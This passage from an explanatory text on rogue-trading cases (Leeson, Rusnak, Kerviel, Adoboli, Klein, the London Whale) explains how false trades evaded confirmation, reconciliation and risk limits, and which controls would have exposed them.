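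Cronin's own supervision had a weakness similar to the confusion over who supervised Leeson. Allied Irish Banks had sent him to Baltimore in 1989 to keep some control over its American subsidiary. He formally reported to Allfirst's managers, but he usually settled important questions with colleagues in Dublin before seeking approval in Baltimore. Allfirst's chief executive wanted to supervise him more closely but believed Dublin would object to a change in his reporting line. The investigators concluded that this partly dual arrangement made his supervision less consistent and reliable.

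### Kerviel's trading assistant

Société Générale had drawn its reporting lines better. Kerviel's trading assistant belonged to the operations division, which was independent of the front office, and part of his job was to make the first check on Kerviel's trading. Yet according to *Mission Green*, the assistant entered almost 15% of Kerviel's fictitious trades, including 102 whose counterparty field contained a placeholder such as "pending" or the name of another group company.

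The assistant also entered seven provisions of more than €50 million each in 2007 and 2008 without obtaining a valid explanation for them. Provisions were normally a few hundred thousand euros and rarely exceeded €1 million. The one he entered on 10 January 2008 was for €1.5 billion and hid Kerviel's 2007 gains. Requiring a second approval for anything above €1 million would have stopped all seven and rarely delayed legitimate work.

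The bank suspected collusion, and its strongest evidence was an email the assistant sent to Kerviel on 31 December 2007 with a valuation of €1,464,129,513 in the subject line. The investigators calculated that Kerviel's hidden earnings on that date were €1,487 million, and argued that nobody could have arrived at the number in the email without knowing about the fictitious trades. This is a serious argument, but the assistant could have known about the trades without knowing that Kerviel was hiding them from the bank. The investigators could not question the assistant because of the criminal inquiry, and left the matter to the courts. Kerviel later stood trial alone, and no court found the assistant complicit.

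The separation failed whether or not the assistant understood what he was entering. Other control staff took questions about Kerviel's trades to the assistant first, because he was their main contact for the desk. In July 2007 the middle office asked him about a discrepancy between the front office's figures and the accounts. He asked Kerviel and passed on the answer unchanged. Because Kerviel's explanation came from someone in an independent department, it looked more credible than if Kerviel had given it himself.

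## Confirming and reconciling trades

Jérôme Kerviel's explanations satisfied colleagues at Société Générale until a supposed counterparty failed to recognise his trades. Banks try to check with the counterparty much earlier through confirmation, ideally on the day of the trade. Reconciliation then compares the booking with other records. Both checks need at least one piece of evidence that the trader cannot write or edit.

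### The procedure

Suppose a trader in London books the purchase of a currency option from a bank in Tokyo. The back office sends the Tokyo bank its own statement of the terms, including the amount, price, expiry date and settlement date, and compares the reply with the booking item by item. Staff should take the bank's contact details from records that the trader cannot change and receive the reply directly, because a trader who supplies the phone number or delivers the reply can confirm his own trade.

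Some back offices wait for the counterparty to send a confirmation first. This can reveal a real deal that the trader never booked, because the counterparty will still confirm it. But nobody sends a confirmation for a fictitious trade, and its absence is easy to overlook among confirmations that are merely late. After the Allfirst fraud, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz and Promontory Financial Group recommended that the bank send its own confirmation for every trade, even when no cash moves. They also recommended that it ask all its counterparties once a year to confirm their open trades as of a single date. If the dates differed, a trader could move a false trade from one counterparty's name to another's between checks.

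In its guidance *Unauthorised trading* (2011), the Swiss financial regulator FINMA extends confirmation to trades between desks of the same bank. It also tells banks to escalate trades that stay unconfirmed and to keep the front office from influencing the confirmation process.

Reconciliation catches fictitious trades that confirmation misses. Suppose the trader in the earlier example hides the purchase of 1,000 index futures by entering a fictitious sale of 1,000 at the same price. The bank's risk report then shows no net position. When the index falls 60 points, a false gain of €600,000 cancels the real loss. The table shows where the deception would still be visible.

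| Records compared | What staff would find |
|---|---|
| Front-office positions and the broker's statement | A sale of 1,000 contracts that the broker does not list |
| Expected and actual cash | A margin call for €600,000 when the desk's records show that it owes nothing |
| Front-office profit and the general ledger (the bank's main accounts) | A payment of €600,000 with no loss to explain it |
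| The books of two desks, if the trader named another desk as the buyer | A sale with no matching purchase |

To keep a false trade from being discovered, the trader has to withdraw it before each comparison or give it some feature that exempts it from comparison. Otherwise, he has to persuade someone to accept the mismatch.

Staff should record the age of every break, because most typing errors disappear within a day or two and a break that lasts two weeks deserves a manager's attention. But a trader can reset the age by cancelling one false trade and entering a similar one, so the bank also needs to know how much each trader has outstanding in total and how staff closed earlier breaks.

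Staff put items that nobody can explain into a suspense account until someone resolves them. This lets them close the day's books, but a trader can also use such an account to hide losses, as Leeson did with his supposed error account, 88888. Staff should clear an item only on outside evidence, such as a corrected statement from the broker or the arrival of the missing cash. A correcting entry from the trader makes two records agree but doesn't show that either is true. FINMA expects banks to reconcile suspense accounts in full and to control who opens and closes accounts, including inactive ones.

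### Rusnak's pairs of options

John Rusnak, the currency trader at Allfirst, lost heavily around 1997 by buying Japanese yen for future delivery before the yen fell. He hid the losses with fictitious options, which he usually entered in pairs. Both options in a pair had the same supposed counterparty, currency, strike price and premium (the fee for the option), but one expired the same day and the other several weeks later.

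Suppose ¥5 billion is worth $40 million. Rusnak records the sale of an option that entitles a bank in Tokyo to sell Allfirst ¥5 billion for $50 million. The option is deep in the money, meaning its holder could make $10 million by exercising it at once, so a premium of $10 million looks reasonable. He also records the purchase of an option from the same bank for $10 million, with identical terms except that it expires in a month.

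| | Option sold, expiring today | Option bought, expiring in a month | Net cash | Effect on Allfirst's books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When he enters the pair | Liability of $10 million | Asset of $10 million | None | None |
| The next morning | Gone | Asset of $10 million | None | False gain of $10 million |

In this example, Allfirst now appears to own a $10 million asset it paid nothing for, which hides $10 million of real losses. When the second option is about to expire, Rusnak enters new false options to replace it. By the end of 2000, his false assets totaled $300.8 million. They also made his real positions look hedged, which lowered the bank's estimate of his risk.

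The pair of options makes no economic sense. An option that lasts a month should normally cost more than one that lasts a day. And a bank that had paid $10 million for the right to sell yen for $10 million more than they were worth would be very unlikely to let that right lapse the same afternoon. But Allfirst produced no report of expiring one-day options, and its system did not alert anyone when a counterparty let a profitable one expire unused.

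In 2001 Rusnak also used false trades to hide debts. He raised $300 million by selling five real one-year options that were deep in the money. These were in effect loans to Allfirst, since the buyers paid large premiums upfront and could expect to get the money back later. He then entered false trades in which Allfirst bought the options back, which removed the debts from its books. By the end of the year, $380.8 million of the hidden loss consisted of unrecorded liabilities like these, and $293.2 million consisted of false assets. The buyers were real banks, including Citibank and Bank of America, and had good reason to keep accurate records of what Allfirst owed them. If Allfirst had asked each of them for a list of open trades, the lists would have included the missing options.

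Two other outside records might have helped expose the false trades. Rusnak did most of his real trading through prime brokers, banks that settled his deals and combined them into one contract with Allfirst. Cash changed hands only once a month, so he could enter false deals in the records of these accounts and reverse them before the settlement date. The brokers who arranged trades also sent bills, which covered only real trades, but Rusnak himself checked those bills at Allfirst.

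### Why the back office stopped asking

Allfirst's policy was to confirm every trade. At first Rusnak forged confirmations from brokers, but after September 1998 he rarely needed to. He had apparently persuaded the employee responsible for confirming his options that pairs of options required no confirmation because no net cash moved. The supposed counterparties were the Tokyo and Singapore branches of large banks, so checking meant phoning in the middle of the night.

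The employee later claimed that more senior staff had approved the exception at a meeting in early 2000. The investigators could not get anyone else to confirm this, and the practice had begun well before then. The argument for the exception was also wrong. A cash payment is one of the few events that might expose a false trade by accident, so trades without one need confirmation more than others do.

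Staff also had reason to think that confirmations did not matter to their managers. Around June 2000 the back office asked Rusnak about a trade that lacked a confirmation. He produced a document showing that he had made the trade that same day, although he had booked it earlier. Treasury managers accepted the document without considering that he might have made the trade only after being asked about it. A vice president in the back office suggested telling the internal auditors about problems with confirmations, but nobody did.

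Early in December 2001, this employee's supervisor noticed two option tickets on his desk with no confirmations attached. The employee explained that the trades offset each other and involved Asian counterparties. The supervisor replied that every trade needed confirmation, and that these two did not offset because they expired on different dates. He says he told the employee to confirm them and all similar trades, but the employee remembers only an instruction to look into it. The supervisor heard of no problem and assumed the trades were genuine.

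On 30 January 2002 he found two more unconfirmed tickets. A search turned up 12, and this time the employee phoned the banks in Asia that night. Those he reached either had no record of the options or did not trade such options.

A back-office manager then made the mistake of telling Rusnak about the problem, which gave him another chance. He offered to get the confirmations from his broker. By the next morning, 12 documents with counterfeit bank logos were on the employee's desk. Rusnak had made them on his own computer and kept them in a file called "fake docs". Staff thought they looked false and insisted on confirming by phone. On Sunday night, three of them stayed until one or two in the morning trying to reach Rusnak and the Asian banks. Rusnak did not come to work on Monday.

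The delay between December and the end of January added relatively little to Allfirst's loss, which rose by about $17 million between New Year and 8 February. The bank lost far more during the earlier years without phone calls. At the end of 1999 the hidden loss was $89.8 million, 13% of the final figure, all of it in false assets. When the bank finally checked Rusnak's trades with 71 counterparties, it found that every trade with the 19 Asian counterparties was false.

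### One option out of 63

Allfirst's internal auditors had a good chance to find the fraud in August 2000, when they tested whether the back office had properly confirmed 25 transactions. Most of the 25 were exchange-traded products, which are hard to fake because the exchange has its own record. Only one was a currency option, and it was genuine, although roughly half of the 63 currency options on the books were false.

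If 31 of the 63 options were false and the auditors chose at random, the chance that one option would be genuine was 32 in 63, and the chance that three would all be genuine was 32/63 × 31/62 × 30/61, or about 12%. The chance of finding at least one false option therefore rises quickly with the number tested.

| Currency options tested | Chance of including a false one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49% |
| 2 | 75% |
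| 3 | 88% |
| 5 | 97% |

The investigators made the same point with similar figures, though their 86% for three options is slightly low. The sample of 25 was easily large enough, but the auditors chose the wrong trades. If all 25 had been currency options, the chance of missing the fraud would have been less than one in a billion. Finding the fraud that August would probably have saved at least $390 million, because the hidden loss was still only about $300 million at year-end.

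These odds assume that an auditor who picked a false option would recognise it. An auditor who only looked for a piece of paper in the file could have accepted one of Rusnak's earlier forgeries, so the test has to include a call to the counterparty. Sampling is also much less likely to catch a fraud that has just begun. With three false options among the 63, a sample of five would include at least one only 22% of the time. Auditors can use samples to test whether the back office is doing its job, but the back office has to confirm every trade.

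### How Adoboli hid his positions

Kweku Adoboli worked on the UBS desk that traded exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are funds that trade on an exchange and often track an index. An ETF and a future on the same index gain and lose value together, so traders routinely hedge one with the other. In its first detailed account, UBS (2011) said that Adoboli had bet on American, German and European share-index futures and offset them in the bank's systems with fictitious ETF positions. The desk's overall portfolio would therefore have appeared hedged.

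He used several methods, and each exploited a different gap in the bank's checks.

Some of Adoboli's false trades at UBS were internal. When one desk sells futures to another, the bank's records should show a matching purchase and sale. According to the FSA, the front-office risk system at UBS let a trader enter the counterparty as "internal" without naming a desk or creating the other side of the trade, so Adoboli could record a sale with no buyer. Internal trades are not sent to an outside party for confirmation, so only a comparison between the bank's own desks could expose a false one.

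He also booked real trades late. In the earlier example, entering the purchase of 1,000 futures late would have kept the €600,000 loss out of that day's result. The futures settlement system already contained the trade, so this method produced breaks that staff could see.

Adoboli's false ETF trades could go undetected for longer because he gave some of them deferred settlement dates. A share trade normally settles within days, and staff notice a false one then because nobody delivers the shares or the money. A later date delays this discovery, and a trader may be able to cancel the trade before the date arrives and enter another. UBS staff were supposed to confirm with the counterparty any equities trade that settled more than 15 days after the trade date. In October 2011 UBS (2011) acknowledged that this control had not been operating at the end of 2010, more than eight months before Adoboli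 confessed. The check on cancelled and amended trades of this type had also stopped working effectively, as had the reconciliation between desks.

The bank's investigators found that Adoboli had used concealment methods consistently since December 2008, at first for much smaller positions. The trial judge, Keith (2012), said in *Sentencing remarks of Mr. Justice Keith* that at one stage in 2011 Adoboli's trading exposed the bank to possible losses of $11.8 billion. The jury acquitted Adoboli of false accounting, although he had not disputed what he did. Keith suspected that the jurors were unsure whether Adoboli had booked the fictitious trades mainly for his own financial gain.

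### Breaks and suspensions at UBS

UBS's reconciliations found discrepancies. From June 2011, the unexplained amounts on the ETF desk sometimes exceeded $1 billion, according to FINMA's *UBS trading losses in London* (2012). At the end of July, a monthly balance sheet check found a discrepancy of 209 million Swiss francs. Most of the dates below come from the FSA's notice.

| Date in 2011 | What happened |
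|---|---|
| 8 August | The desk's managers learned of breaks caused by late bookings. Its supervisor told operations staff that Adoboli would deal with them that day |
| 11 August | The July check closed with the CHF 209 million break unresolved |
| 19 August | Staff escalated the break to senior managers. The desk's supervisor also learned of breaks on one-sided internal futures |
| 24 August | Staff formally asked Adoboli to explain the CHF 209 million break. A risk committee discussed it and concluded that no money was at risk |
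| 31 August | Adoboli cleared the break |
| 1 September | Operations staff confirmed that the positions were flat |
| 14 September | Adoboli confessed |

Adoboli told his managers that the internal futures were stand-ins for ETF trades he was making for a provider of such funds. He claimed that he had not had time to enter the ETF trades themselves and that the futures carried the same risk. His managers told him in writing that the practice was unacceptable, but they treated the false entries as sloppy bookkeeping and did not properly investigate them. They could have asked him which provider he meant and then phoned the provider to check that the trades were real.

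He also asked product control for profit-and-loss suspensions, which temporarily leave items out of the reported result on the assumption that they come from booking errors or delays. In August 2011 alone he requested suspensions worth $1.6 billion, about 70% of the bank's eventual loss. A junior product controller accepted them without adequate challenge. Until 18 August the daily profit report did not show suspensions separately, so its readers could not see how much the desk had left out.

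According to FINMA, Adoboli persuaded product control that $1 billion of losses in the trading systems were booking errors that he would soon correct. Johannes Zuidmeer, a former back-office contractor, testified that he had accepted this explanation and let Adoboli hold back a $1 billion loss, MyJoyOnline reported. Adoboli also told a colleague that he had made a "cosmetic adjustment" to the accounts, and was not challenged. Holding back a loss has the same effect as putting it in a suspense account, so the same rule should apply. If the loss had been an error, the broker's statement would have shown that the same day.

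William Steward, an accountant in product control, asked the questions that ended the fraud. He started looking into Adoboli's trades in August after receiving a report of a $3.57 billion discrepancy, according to Bloomberg. Adoboli told him he had taken a shortcut under time pressure instead of booking every trade. "It wasn't very impressive, but it made sense," Steward testified.

By 14 September, Steward was asking about the trades themselves. In a phone call quoted in Euromoney's *Kweku Adoboli*, he could not see why the bank had an asset on both sides of what was supposedly one trade. If a bank buys and sells the same thing and the price falls, it gains on the sale and loses on the purchase, so it cannot be owed money on both. The Local reported that he also warned Adoboli that the bank had a problem if the counterparties did not pay. The counterparties did not exist, and Adoboli confessed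 the same day. By then, the hole in the accounts was more than $2 billion.

### Why staff helped him clear the breaks

UBS's operations staff saw their job as helping traders resolve discrepancies between records, known as breaks. The FSA describes the division's role as facilitation, with efficiency as its main focus. Much of the information it gave managers was meant to help reduce breaks, and little of it could reveal a suspicious pattern in one trader's bookings. Someone judged on clearing breaks can do it fastest by asking the trader what went wrong and letting him correct it. The break closes when the records agree, even if the correction is false.

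Adoboli was also protected because his desk had always produced many breaks, and junior staff had come to expect them. Henry Chu, whose trade-support team had to resolve the breaks, chased Adoboli repeatedly that summer. Chu told the court that he first heard of fake trades when the arrest was on the news, according to Fox Business' *Accused UBS "rogue trader" was chased over problem trades*. Some middle-office staff hoped for front-office jobs, and the FSA thought this may have made them less willing to challenge the front office. This is plausible, but the investigation did not examine individual employees.

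FINMA adds that the control staff understood too little about the trading to dispute what Adoboli told them, and that the control functions never combined their information. Operations staff knew about the breaks, and product control knew about the suspensions. Either alone could pass for carelessness, but together they showed that a trader's records were wrong by huge amounts and that he kept asking colleagues to ignore the losses.

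Accepting the explanations was less foolish than it seems in hindsight. If 999 breaks in 1,000 come from honest mistakes, a clerk can believe every trader, be right 99.9% of the time and finish work sooner. Since the bank can't rely on clerks to be suspicious, it can set an amount above which nobody may close a break without a document from outside the bank, whoever the trader is. At UBS, even a threshold of $100 million would have covered the CHF 209 million break.

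Sergio Ermotti, then the bank's interim chief executive, conceded in a memo to staff that its systems had detected unauthorised or unexplained activity but that nobody had investigated it sufficiently, Private Banker International reported. His account is mostly right but overstates how well the systems worked, because the bank had also stopped carrying out the confirmations that would have checked Adoboli's deferred ETF trades with the counterparties.

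### Macquarie's future-dated trades

A decade later, Travis Klein, a trader on the metals and bulk commodities desk at the London branch of Macquarie, an Australian bank, used a similar gap. Between June 2020 and February 2022 he recorded 426 fictitious trades to hide his losses, according to a penalty notice from the Financial Conduct Authority (2024), the FSA's successor. Closing his positions cost the bank about $57.8 million.

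Every evening, Macquarie's operations staff compared the futures in the traders' system with data directly from the exchanges. The comparison left out any trade whose clearing date was in the future, and no other check covered these trades. Klein could enter a false trade on Monday with a clearing date of Thursday, then, before Thursday, move the date to the following week. There was no good reason for the exemption, because an exchange has a record of a genuine trade as soon as it takes place, so the comparison should have exposed a fictitious trade on its first day.

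Each change of date left a record, and Klein accounted for 9,269 of the 13,311 cancelled, amended or backdated entries on his desk between June 2020 and December 2021, or 70%. His supervisors received a weekly report on such entries, but until May 2021 its summary excluded exchange-cleared futures. After that, the software automatically marked them as explained because the evening reconciliation was assumed to cover them. The reconciliation did not cover Klein's false trades, so neither check caught him. The supervisors also received thousands of lines of raw data, more than they could realistically read.

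Product control asked for explanations of backdated trades only when their net effect on profit exceeded $50,000, and its staff had told Klein this. Two backdated trades that changed profit by +$400,000 and −$360,000 would net to $40,000 and need no explanation. A threshold based on gross changes would have caught both. Klein also gave 46 falsified broker quotes to the staff who valued his positions, some of whom used them without checking with the broker.

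Operations staff twice came close to catching Klein. In July 2020, about a month after the first false trade, they noticed that several of his trades had gone days without a matching exchange entry before he closed them. They discussed this with a supervisor and others, but nobody investigated far enough to explain it. In November 2021, at least one employee knew that Klein was giving trades future clearing dates, but the fraud continued for another three months.

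On 23 February 2022 Klein closed a trade and then reversed the closure, which caused a breach to appear in a routine report on risk limits. He confessed at a meeting the next day. The regulator fined Macquarie £13 million and banned Klein from the industry. It would also have fined him £72,000 if not for his financial hardship, according to CMS's *FCA* (2024), a law firm's summary of the case. Macquarie knew about the flaws in its reconciliation before Klein entered his first false trade, but it added a check on future-dated exchange trades only after he confessed.

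## Setting limits and measuring positions

A limit caps how much a trader or desk may hold or lose, and banks usually compare positions with limits at least once a day. At Macquarie, Travis Klein confessed the day after he triggered a breach in the bank's report on risk limits. But the comparison relies on the bank's own records, so a fictitious trade that escapes confirmation and reconciliation can also make an enormous position appear to be within its limit.

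### What banks limit and who enforces it

Banks commonly use four kinds of limit, and a false offsetting trade affects each one differently.

| Limit | What it caps | Effect of a false offsetting trade |
|---|---|---|
| Net position | The difference between purchases and sales | The position looks smaller |
| Gross position | Purchases and sales added together | The position looks larger |
| Loss, or "stop-loss" | The loss over a day or month, after which the trader must cut the position | The loss looks smaller |
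| VaR | The loss that the bank expects the desk not to exceed on, say, 99 days in 100 | The risk looks smaller |

A net limit suits a desk that hedges, but lets it build up huge offsetting positions. A gross limit prevents this but can block legitimate arbitrage. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) explains that the price differences in arbitrage are often so small that traders need many deals, some of them large, to earn much. A stop-loss takes effect only after the desk has lost money. Value at risk (VaR) measures the risk of bonds, shares and currencies on a single scale, but it depends on an estimate of how much their prices will move.

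The people who set a desk's limits and measure its positions should not be paid from its profits. At Société Générale, senior management authorised an overall amount of risk. A separate risk division set limits for individual desks and checked their positions against them, while desk managers had to keep within the limits. This separation was sensible, but the risk division took its data from the front-office system, where traders could enter false trades.

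Someone also has to find out why a breach happened. Allfirst had a $100 million credit limit for currency dealings with UBS, and John Rusnak once exceeded it by $86 million. According to Wachtell Lipton and Promontory Financial Group, the bank recorded the cause as "trader error", and similar errors accumulated for the rest of the year. The middle office and the credit staff each thought the other was responsible for investigating breaches. A bank can avoid this by making one person responsible for obtaining an explanation and by letting only someone outside the desk approve exceptions. But the limit still has little effect if managers routinely excuse breaches, as they did at UBS.

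### How a false trade changes the figures

Suppose a trader holds $100 million of a foreign currency whose daily price changes have a standard deviation of 0.6%, or $600,000 on this position. If the changes follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the loss will exceed 2.33 standard deviations on one day in 100. The 99% one-day VaR is therefore 2.33 × $600,000, or about $1.4 million.

In a year of 250 trading days, the bank should expect to lose more than its VaR on two or three. VaR doesn't measure how much more. Some banks therefore also calculate expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 1% of days, which here is about $1.6 million.

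Suppose the bank limits the net position to $50 million, the gross position to $150 million and VaR to $700,000. The trader enters a fictitious sale of $90 million.

| | True figure | Reported figure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net position | $100 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| Gross position | $100 million | $190 million | $150 million |
| 99% one-day VaR | $1.4 million | $0.14 million | $0.7 million |
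| Loss if the price falls 1% | $1 million | $0.1 million | None |

The trader has broken the net and VaR limits, but the report shows only a breach of the gross limit. A better statistical model would not help, because the error is in the recorded position, not the volatility estimate.

### Kerviel's €49 billion position

Jérôme Kerviel's desk at Société Générale had a limit of €125 million on its net position. According to Société Générale, his manager properly checked the desk's position against this limit, but the figures included Kerviel's false trades.

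Kerviel mainly used index futures, including those on the DAX, an index of German shares. A long position gains when prices rise, and a short position gains when they fall.

| Date | Kerviel's hidden position |
|---|---|
| July 2005 | About €10 million of Allianz shares; his first fictitious trades date from around this time |
| August 2006 | About €140 million of shares |
| End of February 2007 | €2.6 billion short in DAX futures |
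| End of March 2007 | €5.6 billion short |
| 19 July 2007 | More than €30 billion short; he cut the position in August and rebuilt it from September |
| 31 October 2007 | €30 billion short |
| 31 December 2007 | No index position, and a profit of €1.5 billion for the year |
| 18 January 2008 | €49 billion long, built up since 2 January |

The last position was 392 times the desk's limit. A 1% fall in the indices would have cost the bank €490 million. Closing the position between 21 and 23 January cost €6.4 billion, and subtracting the 2007 profit gives the published loss of €4.9 billion.

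The bank could strictly enforce the same limit on positions it could see. On 24 October 2007, its risk staff wrote to the desk about a breach of €10 million from overnight holdings in three companies' shares. Kerviel, who had taken those positions, confirmed the breach, and a week later his hidden futures position was €30 billion.

He used three techniques to hide his positions and earnings:

- **Fictitious offsetting trades.** Investigators counted 947 of these, which cancelled out his real positions and the gains or losses on them. Kerviel deleted them before anyone confirmed or settled them.
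- **Pairs of trades at false prices.** These hid profits he had already realised, and the investigators counted 115 such transactions. On 1 March 2007 he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in the solar company SolarWorld at €63 and selling the same number at €53. This left no position but created a false loss of €22.7 million.
- **False provisions.** He made at least nine false adjustments to the valuation of his trades. The bank checked provisions only at the end of the month, so he could use one for a few days and then remove it.

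Few people outside the bank could have exposed the 947 trades, partly because only two of them named an outside bank as the counterparty. In 743 cases, the counterparty field was blank or contained a placeholder such as "pending", and the other 202 named a company in the Société Générale group. Some of the blank entries may have been honest mistakes, but the investigators thought there were too many for most of them to be.

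Placeholders were useful to Kerviel because a trade with one counted immediately in the front office's risk calculation but did not pass into the back-office systems. Trades within the group needed no confirmation, and the bank reconciled them only once a month.

Kerviel also set the start dates of many trades well after the deal date, much as Adoboli and Klein later used distant settlement and clearing dates. The bank followed market practice and confirmed such trades only about five days before they started, so he could cancel a false sale just before it was due for confirmation and enter another.

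Société Générale had no check on trades with deferred start dates or on positions with a high face value. A bank could confirm every trade promptly and not let a trade reduce a net position until it is confirmed. This would produce some false breaches when confirmations of genuine trades were late, but it would have made nearly all of the 947 trades useless for getting under the limit.

### False inputs at Allfirst

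Rusnak had a much smaller limit than Kerviel's desk. Allfirst capped the VaR of all its currency trading at $2.5 million and gave him $1.55 million of that. At the volatility in the earlier example, his limit would allow a position of about $110 million.

Allfirst's software simulated 1,000 possible changes in exchange rates and their volatility, and took the tenth-worst result as the 99% VaR. Rusnak lowered the result with his bogus options, and also tampered with the calculation directly by reporting false "holdover" trades. These were deals he claimed to have made after a late-day cut-off, so they would not yet be in the trading system.

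The employee who calculated Rusnak's VaR was supposed to check it independently, but she took his holdovers, trades not yet entered in the trading system, from a spreadsheet that drew on his own computer. Wachtell Lipton and Promontory Financial Group report that false holdovers appeared on 52 of 58 days sampled over three months. Sometimes he left the same one in place for three days. A genuine holdover would have reached the trading system the next day, so comparing the spreadsheet with the system would have exposed him. Internal auditors and risk-control staff knew that he often reported holdovers, but nobody made the comparison.

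The bank's systems showed Rusnak rarely exceeding his limit. Yet his hidden loss grew by about $373 million in 2001, an average of roughly $1.5 million per trading day, which was as much as his limit implied he should lose on only one day in 100. VaR was the only measure of currency-trading risk in the briefing books for the committee of senior managers that oversaw such risks, so they had no other figure to compare it with.

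### Known trades at JPMorgan

JPMorgan Chase's loss in 2012 shows how limits can fail without fictitious trades. Bruno Iksil worked for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits. He traded credit derivatives, which pay out according to whether companies repay their debts. Other traders nicknamed him the "London Whale" because his positions were large enough to move the market.

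In January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million. Managers temporarily raised the limit, and at the end of the month the bank introduced a new VaR model that roughly halved the office's measured VaR. Over the first quarter, the portfolio tripled to $157 billion. US Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of the year. The portfolio eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

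JPMorgan's own inquiry found that the new model relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably made volatility look half as large as it was. The bank went back to the old model in May.

Preventing this loss required people outside the office who could refuse a higher limit and make the traders sell. Perfect confirmation of every trade would not have prevented it, because the positions were real and the bank had recorded them. A bank can also make changing models safer by reporting the old and new figures side by side for several months. If either figure halves while the portfolio triples, somebody should have to explain why before the desk can use the extra room under its limit.

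### Traders who disregard extreme losses

Even an accurate VaR and a strict limit may not restrain a trader who cares little about the size of a disastrous loss. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, model a trader whose dislike of losses grows more slowly than the losses. To such a trader, losing $1 billion is much less than ten times as bad as losing $100 million. They point out that this can be rational, because the trader would be fired for either loss.

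This trader can easily evade value at risk (VaR), because it leaves out the worst 1% of outcomes and so would not count the ruinous loss in the earlier doubling example.

Expected shortfall would include that ruin in its average. But a trader can evade this measure too, by making the disaster rarer and larger. Suppose the limit on expected shortfall is $1.6 million. The trader wants to earn k₁ almost all the time and accepts a result of k₂ with a small probability α. The most extreme k₂ that stays within the limit is

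k₂ = (pL − (p − α)k₁) / α,

where p is the 1% tail and L is the worst average result allowed in it, here −$1.6 million. If k₁ is $10 million and α is 1 in 10,000, then k₂ is a loss of $1.15 billion. Making α smaller makes the loss larger. Because the trader's dislike of the loss grows more slowly than the loss itself, the disaster weighs less and less in the decision.

Armstrong and Brigo prove that, under their assumptions, the highest expected utility such a trader can approach is the same with or without the limit. The result covers both VaR and expected shortfall, but it requires three strong assumptions about the market and the limit:

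- The trader can buy or sell any pattern of gains and losses at a known price.
- For rare enough disasters, the price of protection can be any multiple of the average payout.
- The bank applies the limit only to the final result, without checking the position along the way.

The result for expected shortfall depends heavily on the assumption about prices. In the example, the trader in effect sells insurance for $10 million that pays out $1.16 billion on one day in 10,000. The average payout is $116,000, so the buyer pays 86 times what the insurance is worth. At fair odds, the same limit would hold the trader's regular gain to about $16,000. Expected shortfall is therefore a much better defence than VaR in practice, even though the theorem gives the same result for both.

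One proposal is to set limits that penalise large losses more than proportionally. Under a limit based on squared losses, for example, doubling a possible loss while halving its probability would double the penalty.

Checking the limit throughout the day also helps. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020) study the same kind of trader under a continuously applied limit in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*. If the trader can hold only the asset itself, the limit works whenever the asset's Sharpe ratio (its expected return above the interest rate, divided by its volatility) is below a threshold. For a 99% one-day VaR and an interest rate of zero, their formula gives a threshold of about 37. The asset in their numerical example has a ratio of 0.6, so the condition is easy to meet. The limit then amounts to a cap on the size of the position.

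The size of the limit still matters. In one example from Armstrong and colleagues, if the limit is above about 130% of the trader's starting capital, a risk-averse manager is worse off than if the trader had never traded. They also argue that the limit may stop working if the trader can use options, because the trader can keep replacing one bet on a rare disaster with another.

Both papers assume that the bank measures the trader's positions correctly. Kerviel's largest bets were in futures, which gain and lose value with the index, so an accurate daily limit should have restrained him. Leeson and Rusnak also sold options, for which a bank needs to estimate the loss in specific disasters, such as a 20% fall in a single day, regardless of how likely they are.

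### Gross size, margin and cash

A bank can look for false trades in figures that such trades do not reduce. Gross size is the easiest of these to obtain. In March 2000 Citibank asked Allied Irish Banks, Allfirst's parent company, whether Allfirst could cover a payment of more than $1 billion. Staff found that Citibank owed Allfirst even more, so the net amount was harmless. Wachtell Lipton and Promontory Financial Group note that nobody asked why the gross amounts were so large. From June 2001 Rusnak's treasurer received daily reports on his trading volume, which reached nearly $4 billion on some days. Allfirst budgeted only $1 million to $2 million in annual revenue from all its currency trading.

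The investigators recommended limits on gross as well as net positions. Société Générale had drafted a similar rule just before it discovered Kerviel's fraud. A January 2008 update to its trading manual made managers responsible for checking both gross and net positions daily, but the bank had not yet circulated the update.

A false trade that hides a real risk can also make the bank appear exposed to another. Early in January 2008, Kerviel changed the supposed counterparty on eight false forwards from a group company to an outside broker. The bank now appeared to depend on that broker for payment, and because the broker had no agreement to provide collateral, a measure of possible losses if it defaulted jumped to €2.3 billion. Kerviel cancelled the trades, but they were still in the data for the bank's year-end capital calculation, and the resulting questions led to him being caught.

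Gross limits are less useful when the trader leaves real trades out of the reports, as Leeson did at Barings. Margin is better evidence then, because the exchange demands cash for every position it has on record. By 24 February 1995, according to the Board of Banking Supervision, Barings had provided £742 million to its Singapore futures subsidiary, more than twice the bank's capital.

Leeson's authorised arbitrage could not easily explain such a sum. If he had bought futures in Singapore and sold the same amount in Osaka, a price fall would have caused a loss in Singapore and an offsetting gain in Osaka. Barings would have needed deposits on both exchanges, but the daily margin payments should have roughly cancelled out. London recorded part of the money as loans to clients without matching it to what particular clients owed. Someone could have asked for a list of those clients before sending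 the next payment.

Société Générale also had informative margin records, but staff looked mainly at totals. A dedicated team provided deposits to the bank's futures broker, mostly in bonds. From April 2007, about a quarter of the net deposits required by the broker's Frankfurt office were for Kerviel's main account, and the share reached 60% in early November. The broker's daily statement listed the requirement for each account, but the team only had to cover the total. The team did not know that this account belonged solely to Kerviel's main trading book.

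When the bank ran short of bonds, it paid the rest of the deposit in cash. It made one such payment of more than €500 million in 2007 and five in the first 18 days of 2008. If the deposit was 10% of a position's value, €500 million would support a €5 billion position, 40 times the desk's limit. The back office checked that the broker had calculated the amount correctly, but nobody had asked it to check whether the amount made sense. A monthly spreadsheet that divided the cost of deposits among trading books went only to a manager five levels above Kerviel.

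Daily margin payments were harder to interpret because the bank combined all its traders' margin into one payment. The investigators found no direct relationship between that total and Kerviel's gains and losses before mid-January 2008. This is another reason to examine each account separately.

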